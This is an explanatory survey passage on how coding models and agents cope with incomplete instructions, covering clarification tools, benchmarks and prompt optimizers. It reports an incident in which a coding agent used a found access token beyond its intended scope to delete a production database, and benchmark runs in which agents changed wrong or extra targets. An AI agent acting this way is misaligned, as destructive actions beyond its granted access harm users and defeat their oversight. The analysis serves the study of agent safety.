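### Clarification tools

ClarifyGPT asks questions only when its sampled programs disagree, so collapse is a serious problem for it. Richter and Papadakis simulated its dialogues using GPT-4.1-mini, with another model playing a user who knew the intended behavior. Whenever the programs disagreed, the tool asked a question, added the answer to the description and sampled again. It returned a program once they all agreed.

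The table gives the percentage of tasks in each category. The last column shows how many tasks the model solved from the original description, without any dialogue.

| Description | Solved before questions | Solved after questions | Wrong, no question asked | Solved from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 75.8 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7 | 51.3 | 32.3 | 75.8 |
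| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2 | 13.8 | 49.7 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval, under-specified | 71.4 | 82.9 | 11.0 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, under-specified | 25.2 | 26.4 | 31.9 | 28.1 |

Asking questions helped in every case. It almost made up for the missing information on HumanEval, but closed less than half the gap on the ambiguous MBPP tasks. The tool returned a wrong program without asking anything on 23.0 percent of these MBPP tasks, and returned a wrong program after asking at least one question on another 25.7 percent.

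These later failures arise partly because the tool bases its questions on differences between the programs. Suppose all the programs for task 294 return the largest number, but some crash on an empty list. The tool would ask what to do with an empty list, and the user's answer would make the programs agree without correcting the misunderstanding they share.

Richter and Papadakis also report that harmful collapse on the ambiguous tasks rose from 23.0 to 48.7 percent during the dialogues. A dialogue ends only when all the programs agree, so every wrong final answer counts as a collapse, and the rise does not mean that the questions made the results worse.

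ClarifyGPT also asks unnecessary questions, because coding mistakes can make programs behave differently even when the description is clear. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it with four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 499 tasks with a reference list of questions worth asking. Only 14 to 20 percent of ClarifyGPT's questions matched a listed question it hadn't already asked, and it found 18 to 37 percent of the questions on the list.

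Asking a model directly whether a description is ambiguous may be no better. When Yang, Hu and colleagues tried this with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous descriptions, only about half of those the models flagged were ambiguous, roughly the same share as if the models had flagged every description.

In Fang and colleagues' own method, Contra, a model proposes questions without first needing programs that disagree. Each question has two plausible answers, and the model writes three programs for each answer. Contra keeps a question only if the two sets of programs give reliably different outputs on some shared input. For task 294, the question might be whether decimals count. Programs written for one answer would return 5.5 and programs written for the other would return 4, even if the model would never write the integer version unprompted.

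Between 36 and 59 percent of Contra's questions matched the list, and they covered 35 to 44 percent of the listed questions. But this had little effect on the finished code. In tests with two models, Contra solved 57.3 and 64.6 percent of the under-specified tasks, about one percentage point more than the best alternative in each case. Contra also depends on the model generating the right question.

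*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites the description instead of asking the user about it. Like ClarifyGPT, SpecFix samples programs and treats disagreement among them as a sign of ambiguity. It also runs the programs on any examples in the description, so it can catch some misreadings that all the programs share.

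One task was to write a program that deletes "repeating" connections from a network. If the list contains A–B twice, the program could delete both copies or keep one. An example in the description showed that both should be deleted, but all 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept one. Running the example exposed this error, which checking the programs for disagreement would have missed.

SpecFix then has a model correct one of the programs until it passes the example. The model compares the corrected program with the faulty one and makes a small change to the description to favor the corrected behavior. In this case it added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once, after which DeepSeek-V3 consistently wrote correct programs. When some of the sampled programs already pass every example, SpecFix skips the correction and rewrites the description to favor the largest group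 that passes.

The examples seem to account for much of the benefit. With GPT-4o on HumanEval, reducing disagreement alone raised the share of tasks solved by 0.9 percent, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2 percent, and doing both raised it by 6.8 percent. When a description has no examples, SpecFix can use only disagreement, so it will miss a collapsed reading just as ClarifyGPT does. Richter and Papadakis did not run SpecFix in their simulation, so the table above has no results for it.

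### Redundant descriptions

Examples in a task description often repeat information from the text, and Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) found in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that this redundancy helps when part of the text is missing or unclear. They used a model to delete one constraint from each description, then tested ten code-writing models on the altered descriptions. The average share of tasks solved fell by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench.

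HumanEval descriptions are short, averaging 231 characters. LiveCodeBench problems usually include a full explanation, limits on the input values, rules for the input and output format, and several worked samples. Deleting a constraint from one of these parts often leaves the same information in another.

One LiveCodeBench problem gives two numbers, n and k, and asks for the smallest possible sum of n "distinct positive integers" where no two different members add up to k. Akli and colleagues' version deletes "distinct positive". Read literally, this version has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum arbitrarily low. But one of the samples still gives the answer for n = 2 and k = 6 as 3, which is 1 + 2. Allowing repeats would lower the answer to 2 (1 + 1), and allowing zero would lower it to 1 (0 + 1), so a reader who works through the sample can infer both missing words.

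An example helps only if the competing readings give different results on it, as with the sample files for counting "The". For task 294, the list "pear", 4, 5.5 with the answer 4 would show which reading is intended.

Redundancy may also explain why vaguer descriptions increased harmful collapse on MBPP but not on LiveCodeBench. Richter and Papadakis took their LiveCodeBench variants from Akli and colleagues, and Papadakis worked on both papers, so the two results are not fully independent.

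The deletions changed results on individual LiveCodeBench tasks even though the average drop was small. On average, each model failed 38.7 tasks it had previously solved and solved 29.4 it had previously failed. On HumanEval, each model lost an average of 24.0 tasks and gained only 4.7.

In one of the gains, a model did better without a stated limit on the length of a road. The problem describes cities connected by roads and asks for the shortest distance that visits them all. A traveller who returns to the starting city has to cover every road twice. Ending somewhere else saves the trip back, so the best plan is to start and finish at the two cities that are farthest apart:

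shortest distance = 2 × (total length of all roads) − (longest route between two cities)

Suppose three roads, of lengths 2, 3 and 4, meet at one city. The longest route between two cities is 3 + 4 = 7, and the answer is twice the total road length minus this route, or 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, the model instead subtracted the longest single road and got 18 − 4 = 14. This shortcut is correct only when there is one road.

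The full description limits each road's length to 10⁹, and a note beside one of the samples warns about overflow, which happens when a number is too large for a program to store. When Akli and colleagues left the limit out of their version, the model calculated the longest route correctly. They suggest that the limit and the warning together had led the model to use the shortcut.

They read 54 such gains by Claude Sonnet 4 and attributed 35 percent to a constraint that had suggested the wrong method and 39 percent to constraint text that had led the model to misread the input format. In their view, particular words and limits can prompt a model to reproduce a memorised solution that doesn't fit the problem.

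That may be true of individual cases, but many of the gains could be chance. Akli and colleagues also tried adding typos and formatting errors, which don't change the meaning. Their counts imply that this turned about 30 failures per model into passes on LiveCodeBench, and about 34 passes into failures. These numbers are close to those for deleting a constraint, which suggests that almost any change to a prompt will flip some results. Lucky gains are also more likely on LiveCodeBench because the models already failed about three quarters of its tasks.

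Akli and colleagues found that 27 tasks improved in at least two models after a deletion, and they take this as evidence that the original wording was at fault. But if the gains had been scattered at random across the 1,055 tasks, around 30 would have improved in two or more models. They describe their study as exploratory and say that confirming the causes would take controlled experiments.

Many of the deletions also did not make the task under-specified in the sense that Richter and Papadakis use. In 20 of the 27 tasks that improved in several models, the deleted constraint was a limit on the size of the input or the values in it. Removing such a limit may change which method a model chooses, but it usually doesn't change the right answer. For example, the shortest distance through a given set of roads is the same whether or not the description limits their length. In task 294, the right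 answer does depend on whether decimals count, so omitting that detail carries a different risk.

Redundancy protected some models less than others. GPT-5-mini solved the most LiveCodeBench problems from the original descriptions, at 52.5 percent, but it also had the largest drop when a constraint was missing, to 48.5 percent.

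## Agents acting on incomplete instructions

A developer who gets ten programs from a vague description can read them and discard them all, but an agent gives less opportunity for review. The model proposes a command, software called a harness runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model stops. The agent may already have deleted something before anyone sees how it interpreted its instructions.

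In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The task concerned the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Notebookcheck reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and didn't stop to ask what to do. Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

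Crane's own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups were in the same volume and were deleted with it. A longer copy of the post on Readwise adds that the newest backup the company could recover was three months old. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

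The incomplete instruction was only part of the problem. Crane writes that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had violated, so it apparently had some relevant rules and didn't follow them. The token also allowed far more than Crane realized. He had created it for routine work on internet domains, and a token limited to that work could not have deleted the volume, whatever the prompt said. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and the Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the same delay now applies to deletion commands sent by programs.

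### One task in 32 wordings

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the PocketOS case as a reason for building UnderSpecBench. The benchmark, published in July, contains 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old repository branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behavior.

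Each task's wording varies in how clearly it states what the user wants done (four levels), how clearly it identifies the object they mean (four levels, from a unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates), and whether it describes a contained operation or one on a shared or production system. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The environment, tools and correct action stay fixed, so differences in behavior between versions come from the wording.

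After each run, a program compares the system with its earlier state. It records a wrong target if the agent changed an object the user didn't mean, and an over-broad action if the agent did more than the task required. One run can count as both. A run is a safe success if the agent did the right thing and nothing else.

The table gives percentages of all runs, except in the last column, which counts only runs in which the agent acted.

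| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-broad | Either violation | Asked the user | Either violation, if it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 | 58 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 | 56 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 56 |
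| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 68 |

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. Its abstract gives the first range as a share of all runs, but its introduction correctly limits it to runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code, for example, had safe successes in 21.4 percent of all runs and violations in 27.0 percent. It therefore acted in 48.4 percent of runs, and 55.8 percent of those were violations (27.0 / 48.4).

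DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83 percent of runs and almost never asked. It would rank first on a test that counted only completed tasks.

Uncertainty about the target caused the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. With the vaguest references, only 8.6 percent were, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1 percent. The ceiling on guessing applies here too, because "the old branch" may fit several branches equally well. But naming the object doesn't prevent every violation, since 31.4 percent of actions were over-broad even when the target was unique.

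The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the wording described a contained operation and in 64.0 percent when it described a far-reaching one. This comparison has only two levels, and the environment was the same in both, so an agent that inspected it may have seen little sign of greater danger.

The models are also fairly small or dated, and they could run commands without human approval, so the rates are unlikely to predict well what would happen at a company that uses a stronger model and reviews risky steps. But a stronger model is not sufficient protection, since the PocketOS agent ran on Opus 4.6.

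### Removing pieces of a task

UnderSpecBench sets the level of vagueness in advance, but a missing detail matters only if the agent can't work it out. *LHAW* tests this by having agents attempt each incomplete task several times. To create one, a model splits a clear task into pieces of information, estimates how important each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, and then deletes one or two.

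If every attempt fails, the missing information is outcome-critical. If some succeed but the attempts end differently, the variant is divergent. If they all reach the same successful result, the deletion is benign, since the agents could evidently infer what was missing. The researchers filter out deletions that create a different but complete task. "Find all users" is a complete request, for example, even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34.

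Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100 percent of the original tasks in MCP-Atlas, a set of tasks that require external tools, where success means at least one good result in three attempts. Its success rate fell to 60.5 percent with one piece of information missing and 38.7 percent with two missing. Letting it question a simulated user who knew the missing information raised those rates by 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points, respectively. The percentages imply that only 38 task variants had a single piece missing, so the 13.2-point gain amounts to five variants.

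The baseline is 100 percent because the researchers selected tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could each solve at least once. They also chose the mix of variants, half of them outcome-critical. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how much a typical omission lowers the success rate. But selecting tasks the model could solve doesn't explain the whole drop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wasn't used to select the MCP-Atlas tasks, and its success rate still fell from 87 to 44.7 percent with one piece missing.

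Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. When researchers replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail entirely sometimes made the omission easier to notice.

### Questions first, building afterward

Clarification is easy when a simulated user knows exactly which piece is missing, but a client who commissions new software leaves out many things at once. In *SWE-Clar* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelancing platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra identified the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers, and two people with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency.

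The agent starts with an incomplete request and a folder of files. It decides what to ask and when to stop, with no limit on the number of questions, whereas ClarifyGPT asks only when the programs it samples give different outputs. GPT-5.6 Luna plays a client who knows the full requirements, and a second copy of the model reviews each reply before the agent sees it.

The researchers then continue from the end of the conversation in two runs. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, and a model grades the answers. Keeping the runs apart prevents those questions from revealing a requirement to the agent that writes the code.

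| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Score on questions (%) | Requirements passed (%) | Failed requirements it had explained correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 41 |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55 | 81.3 | 85.9 | 45 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54 | 76.8 | 82.4 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 49 | 76.9 | 82.2 | 42 |
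| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49 | 71.8 | 82.7 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39 | 73.2 | 77.8 | 34 |

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but its 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 76 percent includes the scores of the next two models. It also helped write the tests and reference solutions, which may have favored it slightly.

Astra met 88.5 percent of requirements. If its failures were independent, it would meet all five requirements of a task about 54 percent of the time (0.885⁵). The actual figure was 67 percent, which suggests that failures cluster in the harder tasks.

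The last column, calculated from Li and colleagues' results, separates failures to learn a requirement from failures to implement it. Astra had correctly explained about two thirds of the requirements its software failed to meet. For Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, the figure was a third, so their failures more often began with an incomplete or wrong understanding. The separation is imperfect because an agent can leave a detail out of its answer and still work it out while coding.

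In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error for badly formed historical data but return an empty result for a valid, empty history. But its code first converted any input into a list, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty one, so the program never reported the error. Asking the client more questions would not have fixed this, because Luna had already stated the requirement correctly.

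Li and colleagues also gave two of the weaker models different amounts of information. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions helped a great deal, but complete requirements added another 26 points for Luna and 32 for Flash. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed a quarter of the tasks and Flash slightly more. Better questions could probably close much of the gap between the last two columns, but fixing the remaining failures requires better programming.

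The agents stopped asking questions early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The models rarely misunderstood the requirements that the client did disclose. They gave wrong answers for 3 to 6 percent of these and incomplete answers for 2 to 15 percent. Most gaps in the agents' understanding therefore seem to come from questions they never asked.

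Changes to existing software have a similar problem. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 163 real bug fixes and new features, without letting them ask questions. One request was to stop a program from removing spaces when it imported a particular file format, with no mention that its handling of other formats should stay the same. The agents resolved 31.5 percent of tasks on average, and 24.5 to 46.0 percent of runs, depending on the agent and model, were classed as failures to recover an unstated requirement. A model assigned each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. This tends to attribute failures to requirements rather than coding, because requirements come first.

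### When a question is worth its cost

Asking interrupts someone, delays the work and may make the user trust the agent less. Suppose an agent's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question costs c. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c

If an agent is 90 percent sure which branch to delete, and restoring the wrong one takes ten minutes, guessing loses one minute on average. Asking isn't worth five minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess would cause a 30-hour outage, guessing loses three hours on average, and the agent should ask.

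The UnderSpecBench result on reach suggests that agents give too little weight to L. They asked questions mostly when the target was uncertain, and the target is easy to ask about because the agent can list the candidates. A developer can also reduce L directly. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay makes a wrong deletion much less harmful, whether or not the agent asks first.

Clarifying questions bring diminishing returns as an agent asks more of them. *LHAW* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas tasks under different descriptions of the user. When told that the user was a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions over 300 runs and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. With no description, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The 80 extra questions added only 2.3 points, though they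 may still be worthwhile if the user is free to answer them.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of their quality. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points in full task success on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of runs and Sonnet in 73 percent. GPT-5.2 also asked more questions in each of those runs.

The harness affects whether an agent asks questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of UnderSpecBench runs with its developer's harness and 10.5 percent with OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the first harness offers asking as an explicit option. They recommend offering that option and requiring confirmation for irreversible commands. But confirmation protects users only if they read the request, and Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93 percent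 of permission prompts.

The timing of questions also matters. When Li and colleagues let agents ask questions throughout the job instead of only beforehand, Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. They suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers, a problem that also arises when a conversation reveals a task in pieces. Stronger models might handle this mix of assumptions and answers better. The agents also scored lower on the questions about what the client wanted, so they may have learned less before committing to a design.

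### Instructions as evidence

Some of the information an instruction leaves out is already in the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that follows the instruction literally will charge customers twice. Asking the owner might not help, because the owner doesn't know that the payments went through.

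Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the user needs and combine it with evidence from the project. They examined 100 real conversations with coding agents and found that 56 percent of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52 percent of the useful additions made later from the project.

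The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The user knows only some of the requirements and may be mistaken about the cause of a problem, but the files, records or experiments always contain enough evidence to infer the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol met all five requirements on its first submission in 64.1 percent of tasks with complete instructions, but in only 10.9 percent with partial instructions. Across eight frontier models, the drop was 53 to 67 percentage points.

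The models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on the first submission when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when told to follow it literally. A separate planning phase did not raise the share of tasks completed by any of the three models tested with it.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts, including some by much weaker models, and attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. Many of these agents had the information they needed but still got the requirement wrong. In 25 attempts, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own. In 21, a test the agent had run showed the violation, but the agent never corrected it.

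The view seems to conflict with UnderSpecBench, where agents caused damage by inferring a target from whatever they found nearby, but the cases differ in what the evidence supports. Payment logs can show that a customer has already paid, but a list of four old branches doesn't show which one the user wants to delete. Reading the logs changes nothing, so an agent can gather evidence first and ask the user if the request is still ambiguous. Without that restraint, an agent could use "what the user really needs" to justify almost any action, including deleting a volume to fix a credential problem.

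An agent can't find a preference or limit by searching if it exists only in the user's head. Wen, Dong and colleagues tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026) with research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They first collected questions that three junior researchers had revised after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final version contained new information, most often a limit on scope, such as a time period or population (45 percent), or a precise technical term (37 percent).

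They then removed such details from questions in three existing benchmarks and graded the agents' reports against the original questions. With all the removable details gone, scores fell by 26 to 65 percent, depending on the agent and benchmark. One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients whose tonsils had been removed. Without the mention of tonsils, the report by the agent DR Tulu shifted toward bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

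That report may have been a good answer to the question the agent received, so the lower score measures what the user lost, not necessarily a mistake by the agent. Users couldn't detect this loss from the citations, which supported the reports' claims about as often as before, roughly half the time for DR Tulu and 70 percent for GPT-5.4.

The agents rarely asked for the missing details. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked in 13 to 18 percent of runs, and the other two agents in at most 2 percent. More often, an agent that noticed a gap stated an assumption and continued. In three of the four types of vague question, reports with a stated assumption lost more points than reports where the agent showed no sign of noticing a problem, perhaps because agents notice the most serious gaps. A stated assumption lets the reader spot the misunderstanding and ask again, which the scores don't measure,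 but only after the agent has written the full report.

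## Automatic prompt optimization when information is missing

Clarifying questions take up a user's time, so developers often try to improve the prompt in advance. A developer with a few hundred past requests and known good answers can use a prompt optimizer to rewrite it. COPRO-R and the Bayesian optimizer relied on a list of requirements that people had written beforehand. GEPA and MIPROv2 work from examples and a score, so they might find requirements that nobody listed.

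### How GEPA and MIPROv2 search

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, uses two models. An executor does the task, and an optimizer model, often a stronger one, rewrites the executor's prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, describe the procedure:

1. GEPA starts a pool of prompts with a single seed prompt.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool, runs the executor on a small batch of training tasks and scores each output.
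3. The optimizer model reads the prompt, tasks, outputs and scores, plus any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. It then writes a revised prompt.
4. The executor repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA tests the prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. GEPA repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has used up its budget, then returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

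In step 2, GEPA picks at random among the prompts that get the top score on at least one validation task, rather than always picking the prompt with the best average. Each prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of tasks it tops. If prompt A tops 30 tasks, B tops 5 and C tops none, GEPA picks A six times as often as B and never picks C. Because B can still be picked, the search is less likely to get stuck on an early success.

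MIPROv2 chooses an instruction and a set of worked examples together by generating candidates for both and testing combinations. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) ran it with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, which gives 324 possible pairs. MIPROv2 tries only some of these pairs, using the scores so far to choose the next one, much as the Bayesian optimizer does.

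Both optimizers need a set of similar tasks and a score that a computer can calculate. Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asking Questions the Right Way* that a person with one new, complex task has neither. They also argue that optimizers work only with information already in the user's input, so they can't supply a constraint the user never stated.

That claim is slightly too strong, because the examples also contain information. If most people who ask for the maximum of a mixed list want an integer, prompts that ask for an integer will score better, and the optimizer will keep them. Like fine-tuning, prompt optimization can capture what users usually want, but not what a particular user wants.

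### The 60 percent ceiling

The limit on how well a model can guess missing information also applies to prompt optimization. An optimizer adds the same text to every request, so the model still receives identical input from users who send identical words.

Suppose 60 percent of the users who send the description of task 294 want the largest number, and the rest want the largest integer. If the model writes a program for the largest number with probability q, and otherwise writes one for the largest integer, the share of satisfied users is

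0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q ≤ 0.6

If the model originally wrote both programs equally often, it satisfied half the users. The optimizer can raise this to 60 percent by setting q to 1, but success among users who want the integer then falls from 50 percent to zero. The optimizer has caused semantic collapse, but the developer sees only a higher average score.

Context can raise the ceiling, but more examples won't unless they help tell the two groups apart. Suppose the requests come in equal numbers from two apps. In one, 90 percent of users want the largest number, and in the other, 30 percent do, so the overall split is still 60/40. A system that receives the app's name with each request can satisfy 90 percent of users in the first and 70 percent in the second, or 80 percent overall.

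Past examples from the same user help in the same way. Someone who rejected a decimal last week probably wants an integer today. Asking the user a question can remove the ceiling if the user answers correctly. The model can sometimes serve both groups, for instance by showing both values with labels, but this fails if another program expects a single number.

### Vague questions in mathematics, medicine and code

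Richter and colleagues tested both optimizers on four sets of questions with necessary information missing. The grade-school math problems consisted of only the final question, such as "How many boys are in the third class?", without the class sizes. A set of harder math problems also lacked context but kept the four answer options. The medical questions lacked details about the patient, and the coding tasks were the incomplete MBPP descriptions from *When Prompts Go Wrong*.

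The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4.1-mini. The last row adds the reported gaps to the scores for the vague questions. The two rows above it involve a simulated user, described below.

| Prompt | Multiple-choice math | Grade-school math | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague question | 24.8 | 1.1 | 87.7 | 33.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 45.5 | 4.2 | 86.4 | 37.8 |
| GEPA | 42.6 | 1.2 | 87.9 | 34.1 |
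| Simulated user, no guideline | 54.6 | 8.9 | 74.9 | 49.7 |
| Simulated user with guideline | 89.1 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 87.6 |
| Complete question | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.6 | 77.0 |

Missing information lowered scores by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points. The better optimizer recovered 30 percent of the loss on multiple-choice math, 9 percent on code, and 3 percent or less on the other two sets. With Qwen3 32B, neither optimizer recovered more than about a fifth of the loss on any set.

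Part of the recovery on multiple-choice math came from guessing. GPT-4.1-mini originally declined to answer 57 percent of these questions and got about 58 percent of the rest right. With MIPROv2's prompt, it declined 5 percent, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell to about 48 percent. Declining earned no credit, as on most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined.

The grade-school math questions were not multiple choice, so guesses were rarely correct. GEPA's prompt raised the share of questions the model answered from 5 to 84 percent, but correct answers rose only from 1.1 to 1.2 percent of all questions. A developer who deployed this prompt would have had a model that usually answered impossible questions wrongly instead of declining them.

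In GEPA's prompt for the coding tasks, the optimizer model tried to reconstruct missing requirements from test results, and in one case it inferred the wrong rule despite having the right answer. One test expects a function called topbottom_surfacearea to return 78.5375 for a cylinder with a radius of 5. The prompt describes this number as 2πr², the combined area of both ends, and includes an instruction to use that formula. But 2πr² is about 157 for that radius, and the expected value is the area of one end, with π taken as 3.1415.

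### Guidelines for the person writing the prompt

Richter and colleagues' own method, AGOPS, optimizes a guideline for users instead of the text added to their requests. Testing each version on people would be expensive, so a model simulates the user. It receives a vague question, a draft guideline and the reference answer, and writes a fuller prompt. A second model, the solver, tries to answer using only this prompt. GEPA then revises the guideline based on the solver's scores.

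The reference answer represents what a real user knows but forgot to mention. For example, the worked solution to the question about boys includes the number of students in each class.

The resulting guidelines cover details that people easily overlook. One coding guideline is to specify whether a function changes the list it receives and whether a range includes its endpoints. A medical guideline is to include examination findings and laboratory values.

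With these guidelines, the simulated user's prompts did much better than the optimizers' prompts on three of the four sets. Richter and colleagues report gains of 15.5 to 81.7 percentage points, but these compare the simulated user with and without a guideline. On the medical questions, the simulated user's prompts did worse than the original vague question without a guideline, and only 2.7 points better than it with one.

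The main weakness is that the simulated user sees the reference answer during both optimization and the final test. A real student knows the class sizes but not the solution, and a patient may not know their laboratory results. Richter and colleagues call the results an upper bound and have not tested the guidelines with people.

They took several precautions to keep the answer out of the prompts. The simulated user had instructions not to reveal or hint at it. A filter rejected phrases such as "The final answer is". Another filter measured copying by breaking the texts into overlapping six-character fragments and calculating

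λ = (answer fragments in the prompt but not in the question) / (answer fragments not in the question)

If the answer contains 400 fragments that are absent from the question, and the prompt includes 100 of them, λ is 0.25. The limit on λ ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 across the sets and was chosen so that almost all the complete questions would pass. The simulated user had up to eight attempts to write an acceptable prompt. If all eight failed, the solver received the vague question.

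This filter misses paraphrases and can miss a short conclusion taken from a long solution. Richter and colleagues therefore asked another model to reconstruct each reference answer from the prompt. For mathematics and medicine, that model succeeded about as well with the AGOPS prompts as with the complete questions, which suggests leakage was not a large problem in those two fields.

For code, the answers were easier to reconstruct from the AGOPS prompts. Richter and colleagues attribute this to omissions in the original MBPP descriptions. One description, for example, never mentions that the function must return None for an empty string. But the AGOPS guideline for these tasks also told the simulated user to describe "the exact algorithm/logic embodied by the reference answer". A prompt that does this contains much of the solution. The code score of 87.6 percent, higher than the score for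 complete descriptions, therefore partly measures how well a model can turn a described solution into Python.

Richter and colleagues also gave the solver the guidelines as a checklist for asking questions. The simulated user still knew the answer but was told to refuse questions that would give it away. After up to ten turns, success rose by about 33 points on code and 14 points on grade-school math. The gain in math is far smaller than with guided writing, perhaps because the solver must first recognize which facts are missing.

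### What theory says about fixed prompts

An optimizer can also fail when every request has one clear answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits for prompts made of ordinary text. Their setting is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with fixed weights and the same prompt P in front of every query. A task is a list of N queries xᵢ with correct answers yᵢ, and the prompt's loss is

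L(P) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ)

A lower loss means that the model is more likely to produce exactly the listed answers.

One theorem shows that finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, even for a single query and answer, when the prompt's length is limited to a polynomial in the answer's length. No fast method can therefore solve every case unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses a specially constructed transformer for which finding a good prompt amounts to solving a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables.

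The theorem covers the worst case and the exact optimum, so GEPA may still find good prompts for ordinary models. But when an optimizer stops finding better prompts, the developer can't conclude that none exist.

Other theorems concern length. A transformer combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights that add up to one. In a simplified version of the argument, the scores behind these weights lie between −B and B for a given model, so with n tokens, no single token can have a weight above

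e^(2B) / n

As the prompt grows and the query stays the same length, the query's total weight shrinks toward zero. Yu and colleagues show that with a long enough prompt, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability for any two queries that have the same length and last token. Conversely, a prompt much shorter than the answer loses influence as the answer gets longer, because the model's own output fills more of the context.

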